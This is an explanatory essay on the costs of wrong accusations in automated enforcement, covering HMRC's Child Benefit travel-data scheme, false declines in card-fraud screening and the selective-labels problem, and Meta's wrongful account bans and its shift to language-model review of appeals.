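HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax department, pays a weekly Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who emigrate usually lose it, but until a child turns 16 they may never have to confirm that they still live in the country. HMRC estimated overpayments from all causes at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of Child Benefit spending. It began comparing its records with Home Office data on air passengers to find claimants who had emigrated.

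The scheme used data matching, not machine learning. The Home Office returned the names of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Its accuracy therefore depended on the travel records and any further checks. HMRC knew that the records showed intended journeys, some of which never took place. The records also missed the return journeys of people who left by plane and came back by train or ferry.

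For a pilot in 2024, HMRC supplied a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff first checked payroll (Pay As You Earn, or PAYE) records and dropped a case if the claimant seemed to have kept a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments in the remaining cases and asked for proof of residence. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that HMRC confirmed 2,245 of these claimants as ineligible, about 1.1% of the sample. The same rate across all claimant families would mean about 77,000 were ineligible. The pilot was good evidence that HMRC was losing money in this way.

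HMRC had planned to staff the full scheme with experienced investigators from another benefit, but they weren't available in time. It used temporary staff instead, judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the process. Officials made this decision at a working-level meeting in May 2025. HMRC had no single senior official in charge of the scheme, and an internal audit later found that nobody had formally assessed the risk of the change.

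Two other changes made matters worse. The Home Office data now covered absences over five years instead of one, which HMRC hadn't planned and didn't notice until the rollout had begun. HMRC also sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, without first testing the form.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended child benefit payments in each case. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family who never took their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Families in Northern Ireland who flew out from Belfast and returned through Dublin also appeared to have left permanently. About 90% of the claimants HMRC investigated in Northern Ireland proved eligible.

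The National Audit Office compared the outcomes of the pilot and the first rollout as they stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
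| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC thinks the fall from 54% to 38% was mainly because it later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. The longer period probably contributed too, since a family who had spent a few months abroad and come home years earlier could now match. Moving the payroll check explains little of the difference, because both percentages include the families it cleared.

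If HMRC had checked payroll records first, it would not have suspended payments to 5,327 of these families. Even with that check, about half of the people whose payments it suspended would have been eligible. In the pilot, staff did check the records, but 39% of the families whose payments were suspended were eligible. HMRC still regarded the pilot as a success because its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error only half the time.

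By late July 2026, the count had risen to about 14,400 eligible claimants and 9,300 ineligible ones, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). Both totals may include mistakes. HMRC may have accepted some ineligible claimants because it took people's word by telephone, and it ended payments to anyone who didn't reply, including any eligible parents who had missed the letter or found the form too hard.

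The share of closed cases that were ineligible rose from 8% at the end of December 2025 to 41% by the end of February. The December share was low because eligible families had hurried to get their money back, so the December figures greatly overstated the scheme's error rate.

### What the 14:1 return counts

HMRC forecast that the scheme would return about £14 for every £1 spent, preventing £389 million of fraud and error over five years at a cost of £28 million. The travel-data scheme accounted for £366 million of the £389 million, and other Child Benefit work made up the rest. HMRC based the forecast on the pilot, before the problems of the first rollout, and left out the losses of families whose payments it wrongly suspended.

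The scheme might still have looked worthwhile with those losses counted. HMRC expected to find about 75,000 ineligible claims. At the first rollout's error rate, it would also have suspended payments to about 116,000 eligible families. If each wrong suspension did £500 of harm through missed bills, lost time and distress, the total harm would have been £58 million, and the return would have fallen from 14:1 to about 4.5:1. That is still above the 3:1 that the Treasury and Cabinet Office usually expect of such schemes.

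At the same hypothetical £500 of harm per family, sparing 5,327 families would have prevented about £2.7 million of harm, or £112 for each of the 23,794 cases. An up-front payroll check would therefore have been worth doing unless it cost more than £112 a case. HMRC tracked how many claims were non-compliant and how much money it saved, but had no direct measure of what happened to eligible claimants. On those measures, the check would have looked mostly like a use of staff time.

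A savings figure can also make a harsh step seem more valuable than it is. HMRC's estimated £60 million of savings from the first rollout works out at about £6,400 for each ineligible claimant. But HMRC would still have saved most of that if it had written first and suspended payments a month later. The delay would have cost about £117 for a claimant with one child, at 2026 rates. HMRC also suspended payments first to prompt people to get in touch, according to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. People did get in touch, but HMRC had to handle over 22,500 calls.

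### The redesigned scheme

HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October 2025, when calls rose sharply and journalists and members of parliament began to complain, although formal complaints about Child Benefit had not increased. Within two to four weeks, HMRC had stopped opening cases, brought back a simpler payroll check, apologised and begun to restore payments with arrears. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC cited this low figure as a sign that claimants' experience had not been too bad, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation, and most of those with a grievance probably never asked for it.

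The second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. Claimants now have a month to respond before HMRC suspends their payments, and need two kinds of evidence instead of four. Staff check payroll records first, though that cannot help parents who are self-employed or out of work. The travel data include trains and ferries, and HMRC leaves out people who travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland. In almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July, the claimant was ineligible. More than 3,400 cases were still open, and if ineligible claimants again take longer to identify, the final share found ineligible will be higher.

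The new process addresses much of the criticism and still looks for fraud, but it may save less money. Marks told Parliament that HMRC no longer expected to save the roughly £350 million it had forecast and was working with the Home Office to limit the shortfall. One proposal was to search a longer period of travel records. HMRC promised safeguards, such as excluding absences that predated the claim, but a longer search was one of the changes that had added errors to the first rollout.

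### Faulty data and faulty objectives

Errors like those involving an unused plane ticket or a wage averaged over a quarter come from the data or from how an agency reads them. Even an agency that cared only about fairness would wrongly accuse people because of them. The agency's objective is at fault if it gives the agency too little reason to look for such errors, or to act gently while it is unsure.

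In Michigan, weekly wage figures would have prevented many of the false findings, but not all, because wage records cannot show whether someone who was overpaid meant to cheat. An agency that had to answer for false findings would have had good reason to question a sample of claimants in the first months, and it would soon have discovered both problems. Instead, the automatic findings continued for nearly two years, while the penalties brought in money.

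HMRC can't put most of the blame on its data, because it knew the limitations before it started and, when staff were short, dropped a check that had removed many of the errors. Poor supervision is part of the explanation, and the National Audit Office found no sign that anyone set out to deprive eligible families. But HMRC had initially assumed that it would save £128 million in the first year. Waiting for experienced staff would have counted against that figure, which took no account of the 5,327 families wrongly suspended.

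California's case is the hardest to divide in this way. The consultant's warning signs may have been poor, or about as good as anyone could manage during a wave of identity theft. The department kept no measure that could show which, and this is evidence of the priorities it had been given.

The National Audit Office did not want HMRC to stop using travel data, but recommended that it set out how much risk it was willing to accept and monitor claimants' experience alongside its success in finding fraud. Monitoring would help only if the results could change a decision. For instance, HMRC could subtract an estimate of eligible families' losses from the savings it reports to the Treasury. The estimate would be rough, but so was the savings forecast, which HMRC has already had to lower.

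## Payment fraud and wrongly declined purchases

When a bank or shop wrongly declines a legitimate purchase, the industry calls it a false decline. The firm usually doesn't find out about its mistake, because an honest customer tries another card, goes elsewhere or gives up, and a thief does much the same. By contrast, when HMRC wrongly suspends a family's Child Benefit, the family can send in proof, and HMRC learns of its mistake. Few firms can say how many false declines they make.

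### From purchase to decline

An online purchase usually goes through at least two fraud checks. The shop's payment processor scores it first. According to Stripe's *How we built it* (2023), the company's software weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, then allows it, blocks it or asks for a further check. If the processor allows the payment, it goes through the shop's bank (the acquirer) and the card network to the bank that issued the card (the issuer), which runs its own check and approves or declines it. The customer often can't tell which company refused the payment.

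Stripe reports that it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 fraudulent ones and 999 legitimate ones that Stripe wrongly blocks, so about half of its blocks would be wrong even if it caught every fraud. Card issuers' wrong declines are additional.

### Who pays for each mistake

When a thief uses a stolen card number, the real cardholder disputes the charge. The issuer can then take the money back from the shop (a chargeback), even though the shop has already sent the goods. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, shops absorbed 49.9% of losses from debit card fraud at large American banks in 2023, issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. For purchases made without presenting the card, which are mostly online, the shops' share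 was 65.1%.

Payment Expert (2025) reported that users of payment services in Europe bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024. According to PwC Legal, the share ranged from 12% to over 87% across countries.

A wrong decline costs the shop its profit on the sale. The card issuer loses only its interchange, the fee it earns on each purchase. The customer loses time and sometimes the purchase.

Under the removal formula, these costs lead to very different thresholds. If a shop bears the whole cost of a fraud, it loses what it paid for the goods, and its threshold equals its profit margin. A shoe shop with a 10% margin should therefore decline a purchase when the chance of fraud is above 10%, while a software company with an 80% margin should decline only when the chance is above 80%.

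The issuer's threshold can be far lower. American rules limit a large bank's interchange fee to about 25 cents on an average online debit purchase of $64. If shops absorb 65.1% of the loss from a missed fraud and the issuer absorbs the rest, the issuer loses about $22, which gives a threshold of about 1.1%. If cardholders bear half of that remainder, the threshold rises to only about 2.2%. An issuer that also fears losing the customer should set it higher, since a customer's future business is worth much more than 25 cents.

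Both firms must approve a purchase, so the stricter one determines whether it goes through. The shoe shop would accept a purchase with a 5% chance of fraud, but an issuer that counted only its interchange fee would decline it, and the shop would bear most of the loss.

### Limits that count only fraud

Card networks also penalise shops that let too much fraud through. Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for purchases made without presenting the card:

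(fraud reports + disputes) / settled purchases.

Visa's published rules lowered the limit for a shop from 2.2% to 1.5% in the US, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific on 1 April 2026. The limit applies only to shops with at least 1,500 reports and disputes in the month. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) lists a charge of $8 for each report or dispute at a shop over the limit. Mastercard's similar scheme has a first limit of 100 chargebacks and 1.5%, according to TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*.

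A wrong decline does not add to the numerator of Visa's ratio, and it removes only one sale from the denominator, which hardly changes the result. For example, a shop with 100,000 sales of $60 each, a 20% margin and 1,600 reports has a ratio of 1.6%. If it declined another 1,000 purchases, of which 880 were honest and 120 would each have led to one report, it would lose $10,560 in profit on the honest sales and save $5,760 in stolen goods. On those costs alone, it should accept the purchases. But the extra declines would also lower its ratio to 1,480 in 99,000, just under 1.5%, and spare it $12,800 in charges. Overall, the shop would be $8,000 better off declining all 1,000 purchases, including the 880 honest ones.

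Those charges may be higher than the current ones. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a payment processor's help page, reports that Visa revised the programme again in 2026, changing how it calculates the ratios, raising the limits to match and reducing the fees. Lower fees weaken the incentive to decline purchases but don't change how it works.

There is a good argument for a limit of this kind. Without one, the software company with an 80% margin would let through a great deal of fraud, leaving banks with part of the losses and cardholders with charges to dispute. Visa also argues that less fraud means less friction for customers. But if anyone could measure wrong declines, a limit could include a charge for them and still restrain careless shops.

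### Refunds for scam victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. Britain's payments regulator, the PSR (2026), reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months. Bank transfers have no chargebacks, so these refunds gave banks a new reason to stop suspicious payments.

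Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that the monthly value of scams fell about 21% below its 2023 level, equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks told the evaluators that the refund rule was an important reason they strengthened their controls. The rule applied to all banks at once, so the evaluation had no comparison group and could not isolate the rule's effect. Some fraud seems to have moved to international transfers, which the rule does not cover.

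Frontier Economics put the banks' extra costs at £44–56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. This calculation leaves out the harm from genuine payments that banks delayed or refused. If each one caused £10 of harm, between 1.7 million and 2.9 million of them a year would cancel the net benefit. Frontier found more friction, mostly on higher-risk payments, but little sign of serious harm to consumers or businesses. It also considers its estimate of the benefit conservative, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

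Banks elsewhere lose less when they fail to detect fraud. According to the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024.

### How much lost sales push back

Shops want to avoid false declines because they lose sales, and payment processors compete for shops' business partly on approval rates. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* warns that a customer whose card fails at checkout often doesn't try again.

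Estimates of the total loss vary too much to trust. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 2015 report by the consultancy Javelin that put blocked sales at $118 billion and actual card fraud at $9 billion. It also cites false positive rates of 10–15%, at least 100 times the rate Stripe reports for itself. Firms that sell fraud tools have a reason to exaggerate the industry's problem and understate their own error rate, and they rarely define a false decline the same way.

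The $118 billion is also the total price of the blocked sales rather than the profit shops lost. If half the customers paid some other way and the shops' margin was 10%, the lost profit was $5.9 billion, less than the fraud. But 32% of the people in Javelin's survey whose cards had failed said they stopped shopping at the store where it happened, and the profit lost on those later purchases could be larger than the initial loss. A shop can't tell from its own records whether it loses more to wrong declines than to fraud, because it doesn't know which of its declines were wrong.

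### Why a decline hides its own mistakes

If a shop approves a fraudulent purchase, the cardholder usually disputes it within a couple of months, but a declined purchase can't lead to a dispute, whether or not it was fraudulent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this the problem of selective labels, where past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases.

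A social network can have people review a sample of the posts it removed, but reviewing a declined purchase seldom reveals whether the card was stolen. The card issuer can text the cardholder to ask, and some angry customers call, but the people it hears from may not be typical of everyone whose purchase was declined.

A firm can be badly wrong about its own error rate. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud detector that never received the true outcomes of the cases it flagged. The operator believed the false positive rate was 5%, but the true rate was much higher.

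Retraining can make this worse. Suppose thieves use one mobile network for a month, and the model learns to decline every purchase from it. The thieves then move on, but honest customers still use the network. If the firm labels the declined purchases as fraud when it trains the next model, that model learns to keep declining purchases from the network. If the firm leaves the declined purchases out, the next model has no recent purchases from the network to learn from, and may still decline new ones because they resemble fraud elsewhere.

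In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat described a problem Stripe had when it retrained its fraud model. The first model, trained on a year of data with no blocking, did well in tests. A year later, Stripe trained another model using the same method and the same kinds of data, and it did much worse. Fraudsters do adapt, but Manapat thought the main cause was that the first model had been blocking payments, so the new data lacked the outcomes of those payments.

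One standard correction gives extra weight to approved purchases that resemble declined ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that such methods often fail under selective labels. If the firm declines every purchase of a certain kind, it has no approved purchases of that kind to weight.

Researchers still build tests on filtered data. *SR-Fraud* (2026) evaluates a payment-fraud system on 16,140 transactions, 813 of them fraudulent, all of which earlier checks had allowed. Its results can be used to rank systems on those payments, but they don't cover legitimate customers whom the earlier checks turned away.

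Insurers face a similar problem when they investigate only the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that this strategy can prevent a model from ever learning correctly which claims are fraudulent. The paper proposes selecting claims at random instead, with more suspicious claims more likely to be selected.

### Approving a random sample

To remedy this, Stripe let through a few of the payments it would have blocked and observed what happened. Manapat illustrated this with invented numbers. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through. The other 100,000 score above 50, and the system approves a random 5% of them. The firm then multiplies the results from those 5,000 payments by 20 to estimate the outcome for all 100,000.

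| | Scored below 50 | Scored above 50 and released | Estimate for all scored above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 900,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

The firm can now estimate that 80% of its declines are correct, that it catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds (89%), and that it still turns away about 19,000 honest customers. When it trains the next model, it gives each released payment a weight of 20 so that the training data resemble what it would see if it blocked no payments.

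Releasing 5,000 declined purchases lets through 4,000 frauds that the firm could have stopped, which cost $240,000 at $60 each. A much smaller sample would often be enough. With 5,000 releases, the 95% margin of error on the share of declines that were wrong is about 1.1 percentage points. With 500, it is 3.5 points, and the fraud costs $24,000. The firm could still estimate that between 16.5% and 23.5% of its declines were wrong, which is enough to decide whether it has a problem.

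Manapat recommended releasing more payments near the threshold, where the firm is least sure, and very few with the highest scores, since nearly all of those are fraud. Each released payment gets a weight of one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. Payments that had a very small chance of release can distort the estimate. One with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000, and when Stripe first tracked its precision this way, single payments made the figure jump. A thief may also try the same card ten times in a row, so the firm should release or block the whole session together. Otherwise it will count one thief as ten independent results.

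*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel site Booking.com, suggests also using such a control group to find the threshold that minimizes the total cost of the two errors to the firm.

Under the chargeback rules, a shop that never agreed to the experiment often has to pay for the released fraud. A processor that releases payments ought to refund the shop. Visa's ratio also discourages shops from using the experiment to find out how many honest customers they turn away. If Manapat's figures described one shop and each fraud produced one report, releasing the sample would raise the shop's ratio from 1.11% to 1.55%, over the 1.5% limit, and the shop would face a penalty.

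### A bank's card data

A firm can also reduce wrong declines with a better model. Wedge and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Spanish bank BBVA, tried this on purchases made with the bank's cards. They argued that a model should account for how a card's owner normally behaves. Their software generated more than 200 features, many from the card's history, such as its average purchase and the number of countries where the owner had used it. They trained a classifier and tested it on 1.85 million past purchases not used in training.

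| | Legitimate purchases flagged | Frauds missed | Estimated cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
| New model, first threshold | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| New model, tuned to purchase value | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

In the best-known result, shown in the last row, the new model flagged 54% fewer legitimate purchases than the existing system, missed about as many frauds and saved an estimated €190,000. Even so, only about 22% of the purchases it flagged were fraudulent.

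The test replayed old purchases instead of making live decisions, and it covered only cards with at least one fraud. About 2.3% of purchases on those cards were fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.014% in all the bank's data, so precision in ordinary use would probably have been much lower.

The version in the middle row made far fewer wrong flags, but Wedge and colleagues rejected it because it missed more expensive frauds. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of its full value. For wrong declines, they assumed that half the customers would succeed on a second try and that the bank would lose 1.75% interchange on the rest. A wrongly declined €100 purchase therefore counted as a loss of 87.5 cents, and a missed €100 fraud counted as 114 times that.

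Moving from the first threshold to the tuned one saved the bank about €423,000 and added 79,662 wrong flags, a saving of €5.31 per added wrong flag. If the shop's lost profit and the customer's trouble from a wrong decline came to more than €5.31, on top of the bank's lost fee, the tuned threshold was worse overall. That seems quite likely, since the average purchase was well over €100.

### Do firms that bear both costs decline less?

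In theory, a firm that pays for both mistakes should make fewer wrong declines than one that pays mainly for fraud. Amazon comes close, since it sells goods itself and loses both the stock that thieves take and the customers it annoys. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to investigate. In their simplified version, an order of value *v* should pass if its probability of fraud is below

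1 − (*vd* − *c*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*).

Here *m* is the profit margin, *d* is the share of the order's value lost to a fraud, *c* is the cost of an investigation, and *f* is the cost of friction, meaning the future business Amazon loses or the coupon it gives when it investigates an honest customer. With a 10% margin, a 90% loss and a $5 investigation, a $50 order should pass if its probability of fraud is below 20% when friction costs nothing, or below 43% when friction costs $20. For a $500 order, the same increase in friction cost raises the threshold only from 11% to about 14%.

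Amazon's rule penalizes wrong suspicion, as the theory predicts. Butler and colleagues report lower fraud losses since the system went live, but they do not report a drop in the number of honest customers investigated. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same gap. It reports fraud caught and losses avoided in a 30-day live trial at the payments company Ant International. According to WhiteSight, a financial technology publication, Stripe's newer model raised its detection of card testing, in which thieves make small charges to find working cards, from 59% to 97% at its largest customers, with no rise in false declines. This is Stripe's own account and covers only one type of attack.

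A shop that bears the cost of both fraud and wrong declines will still decline too many purchases if it records every decline as a fraud prevented, because it can't see the sales it wrongly lost. And neither the shop nor the bank bears the full loss when a traveller's only card is declined at a hotel desk.

Regulators could test whether the fraud costs banks bear drive their decisions to decline purchases. If so, banks that bear less of the loss should turn away fewer honest customers making similar purchases. American issuers' share of debit fraud losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, partly because more shopping moved online, and European countries divide card losses in very different ways. The Federal Reserve, which surveys large banks on their fraud losses every two years, could also ask them to approve a small random sample of the purchases they would have declined and report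 how many were honest.

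## Account bans and appeals

Social networks usually invite the people they ban to appeal, whereas shops seldom hear from the honest customers they turn away. Companies cite appeals in their defence, since a wrong removal does less harm if someone corrects it. When ABC7 asked Meta about a series of disputed bans, it replied that no system is perfect and that "people can appeal if they think we've made a mistake".

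An appeal undoes the harm only if the user learns what the platform did and why, and then manages to file it. The reviewer must also reconsider the case instead of repeating the first decision. The answer must come in time to be useful, and the platform must make up for what the user lost in the meantime.

An appeals process can leave most wrong bans in place even when users have fairly good odds at each step. Suppose a wrong ban does 100 units of harm if it is permanent and 20 if the platform reverses it after a few weeks. If 90% of wrongly banned users understand what happened, 70% of those manage to appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, the platform reverses about 38% of its wrong bans. The average harm of a wrong ban is then about 70. If leaving a harmful account up does 100 units of harm, the removal formula gives a threshold of about 41%. A platform that assumed it would reverse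 every wrong ban would put the harm at 20 and set the threshold at about 17%.

### What a ban takes away

An account ban is harder to recover from than a removed post, because the user can lose years of photographs, their contacts and the means of telling those contacts what happened. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Duncan Edmonstone, a man with stage four lung cancer, lost access to his online support groups for 12 days.

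One ban can also lead to others. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-hire project because they were linked to a Facebook account that Meta had taken down. Meta forbids banned users to open new accounts, so they may not be able to start again.

The stated reason for a ban can itself cause harm. Meta reports apparent child exploitation to the authorities through an American clearing house, according to Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026). Users whom Meta had wrongly accused of child exploitation told the BBC they feared the police would come to their door. A cost ratio based on the loss of an account would leave out the harm of the accusation.

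### Strikes and single violations

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two ways Meta bans accounts. Under the strikes system, Meta removes a post that breaks the rules and may give the account a strike, which expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning, while later ones lead to restrictions and eventually a ban. Meta can also ban an account for a single violation it considers "egregious", such as sexual images of children or a credible threat to kill someone.

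The strikes system protects users well against isolated errors. Suppose someone makes 100 legitimate posts in a year and software wrongly removes one in every 1,000 such posts. If the errors are random, the user has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong strike, but only about a one in 14 million chance of five. Real errors are less random, so a charity that often posts about breast cancer, or a person who writes in a dialect the software handles badly, may get several wrong strikes for the same reason.

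A rule that bans people for one violation needs a far lower error rate than a strike system, because a single mistake is enough to ban someone. If software wrongly flagged one in a million legitimate posts as child exploitation, and a billion users each posted 100 times a year, about 100,000 people could be wrongly banned every year. Such a rule may be justified for this material, but its bans need more careful review than ordinary strikes.

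Users can't easily tell which penalty they face. According to Meta's *Disabling accounts*, an account with five strikes may face another 30-day restriction or a ban. The Oversight Board found that another Meta page puts the 30-day restriction at ten strikes. The Board also thought it was unclear how a "severe" violation, which leads to strikes, differs from an "egregious" one.

On Instagram, Meta has few penalties between deleting a post and banning the account. It told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts as a punishment. It said it only stops them from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do anyway. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period. With a milder penalty available, Meta could act on weaker evidence with less harm to innocent users.

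### The disputed bans of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, and more than 500 of them contacted the BBC. Many said that Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation. None of the people whose cases BBC News described had learned which post led to the ban. One, a 21-year-old in Texas who wanted to work in juvenile justice, guessed that the software had mistaken her and a friend, both in bikini tops, for children.

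In June 2025, Meta acknowledged that it had mistakenly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem with accounts. It often reversed bans when the BBC asked about them, without commenting on the cases. By July 2026, according to Constantin, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition for an explanation and human review of appeals. Meta's spokesman said that the company was committed to making fewer mistakes, and that all five bans The New York Times had asked about came from its older tools.

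Complaints and petition signatures can't show how many bans were wrong, because some people who complain will have broken the rules and petitions attract sympathisers who weren't banned. But even a low error rate could still have produced thousands of wrong bans. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. If 99% of those removals were correct, 6,350 would have been wrong.

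The strongest evidence of error comes from Meta's own reversals. Instagram banned a former teacher in London, whom the BBC called Ryan, in May 2025 over alleged child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and wrote, "We're sorry we've got this wrong." Hours after the BBC asked about the case, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook too.

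CTV News describes another user who, like Ryan, was banned repeatedly. Meta disabled and restored his 16-year-old account over and over for two weeks, then told him that it could do nothing more to prevent the bans. The account stayed disabled. It had been disabled again so soon after each restoration that Meta had probably not corrected whatever had flagged it.

Some bans were wrong even though the software may have classified the posts correctly. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, and Meta then banned her over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers had posted such material, a higher threshold would not have helped her. She needed Meta to establish who had been using the accounts. She sent it identity documents but made no progress until The New York Times intervened. Meta has reason to be careful with such requests,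 since criminals also use them to try to get into other people's accounts. Constantin notes that in May 2026 hackers exploited Meta's customer-service chatbot in an attack on 34,000 Instagram accounts.

### The Oversight Board's first ban case

In January 2026 the Oversight Board took its first case about a permanent ban, on a referral from Meta. The account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and others contained sexual abuse of her and slurs against politicians. In June the Board upheld the ban because the threats were credible and the user had ignored many earlier penalties.

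The Board also found that Meta had been far too slow. Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, it removed a post that called her a "whore" but left the two threats up. It found them after she complained again. The Board pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

More than 750 people sent the Board comments that met its terms, but most of the comments were about a different subject. Users wrote that they had lost their accounts for reasons they didn't understand, often over alleged child exploitation that they said they had nothing to do with. Many said they couldn't appeal or that their appeals were refused within moments. The Board called this evidence anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to write in, but it matches what the BBC and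 other news organisations had found.

Meta was therefore missing death threats while banning people who had done nothing wrong. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems. Better review can reduce both, though threat reports and appeals may compete for the same employees' time. At the time, a threatened journalist or a wrongly banned shopkeeper was most likely to get a careful review if they knew someone at Meta or in the press.

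The Board set out principles for platforms in general. Platforms should tell banned users which rule they broke and whether software made the decision, and should let them see the reasons even after they lose access to the account. Users should be able to explain themselves in writing when they appeal. Human reviewers should give priority to borderline cases, especially bans for a single violation. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. Under its charter, it also cannot hear ordinary users' appeals against bans. Users in the EU can take a ban to an independent dispute body, but elsewhere usually only Meta reviews it.

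Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues at the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, go further than the Board. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, they propose requiring human review before any permanent ban of an established account run by a person. They would exempt mass-produced accounts from this requirement, since one spammer can create hundreds a second.

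The exception makes economic sense. Suppose a review costs $5 and reviewers catch every error. If 1% of bans on established accounts are wrong, preventing one wrong ban costs $500, much less than the loss of a business. If one in 100,000 bans on new accounts flagged as spam is wrong, preventing one costs $500,000. Temporary restrictions could limit the harm an established account might do while a reviewer checks it.

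### Appeals decided by software

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely more on systems built on large language models and less on outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026). These figures cover moderation in general, so they don't show the share of ban appeals that software decides.

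Meta says that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Both could be true of a system that makes more wrong removals. Suppose human reviewers judge 1,000 posts, half of them bad. They catch 400 of the bad posts, miss 100 and wrongly remove 100 good ones, making 200 errors. A model that catches 10% more violations finds 440 and misses 60. If it makes 13% fewer errors, its total is 174, of which 114 are wrong removals, 14% more than the reviewers made. If Meta counts only wrong removals as errors, then its models make fewer of them than reviewers do. It is unclear from press reports which meaning Meta intended.

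The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the figures come from Meta's own tests. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), employees complained that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts and that Meta lacked good measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects that criticism. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board saw a chance of fewer wrong removals and better explanations to users, but *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

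In appeals, a reviewer's average accuracy matters less than whether it repeats the first decision-maker's mistakes. Suppose Meta wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, with errors unrelated to the first decision-maker's, would restore about 900 accounts. An equally accurate system that tends to make the same mistakes as the first might restore almost none. The Oversight Board made this point when it criticised appeals that repeat the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". It had already seen this in the Al-Shifa case, where Meta rejected an appeal based on its classifiers' scores.

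A human reviewer isn't always independent either, as Ryan's case shows. According to heise, Meta trained its language models partly on past decisions by people who handled appeals. If those decisions included mistakes like the one in Ryan's case, the models may have learned to repeat them. A language model could still be a useful second reviewer if it read the user's explanation and checked for signs of hacking that the first system had not considered.

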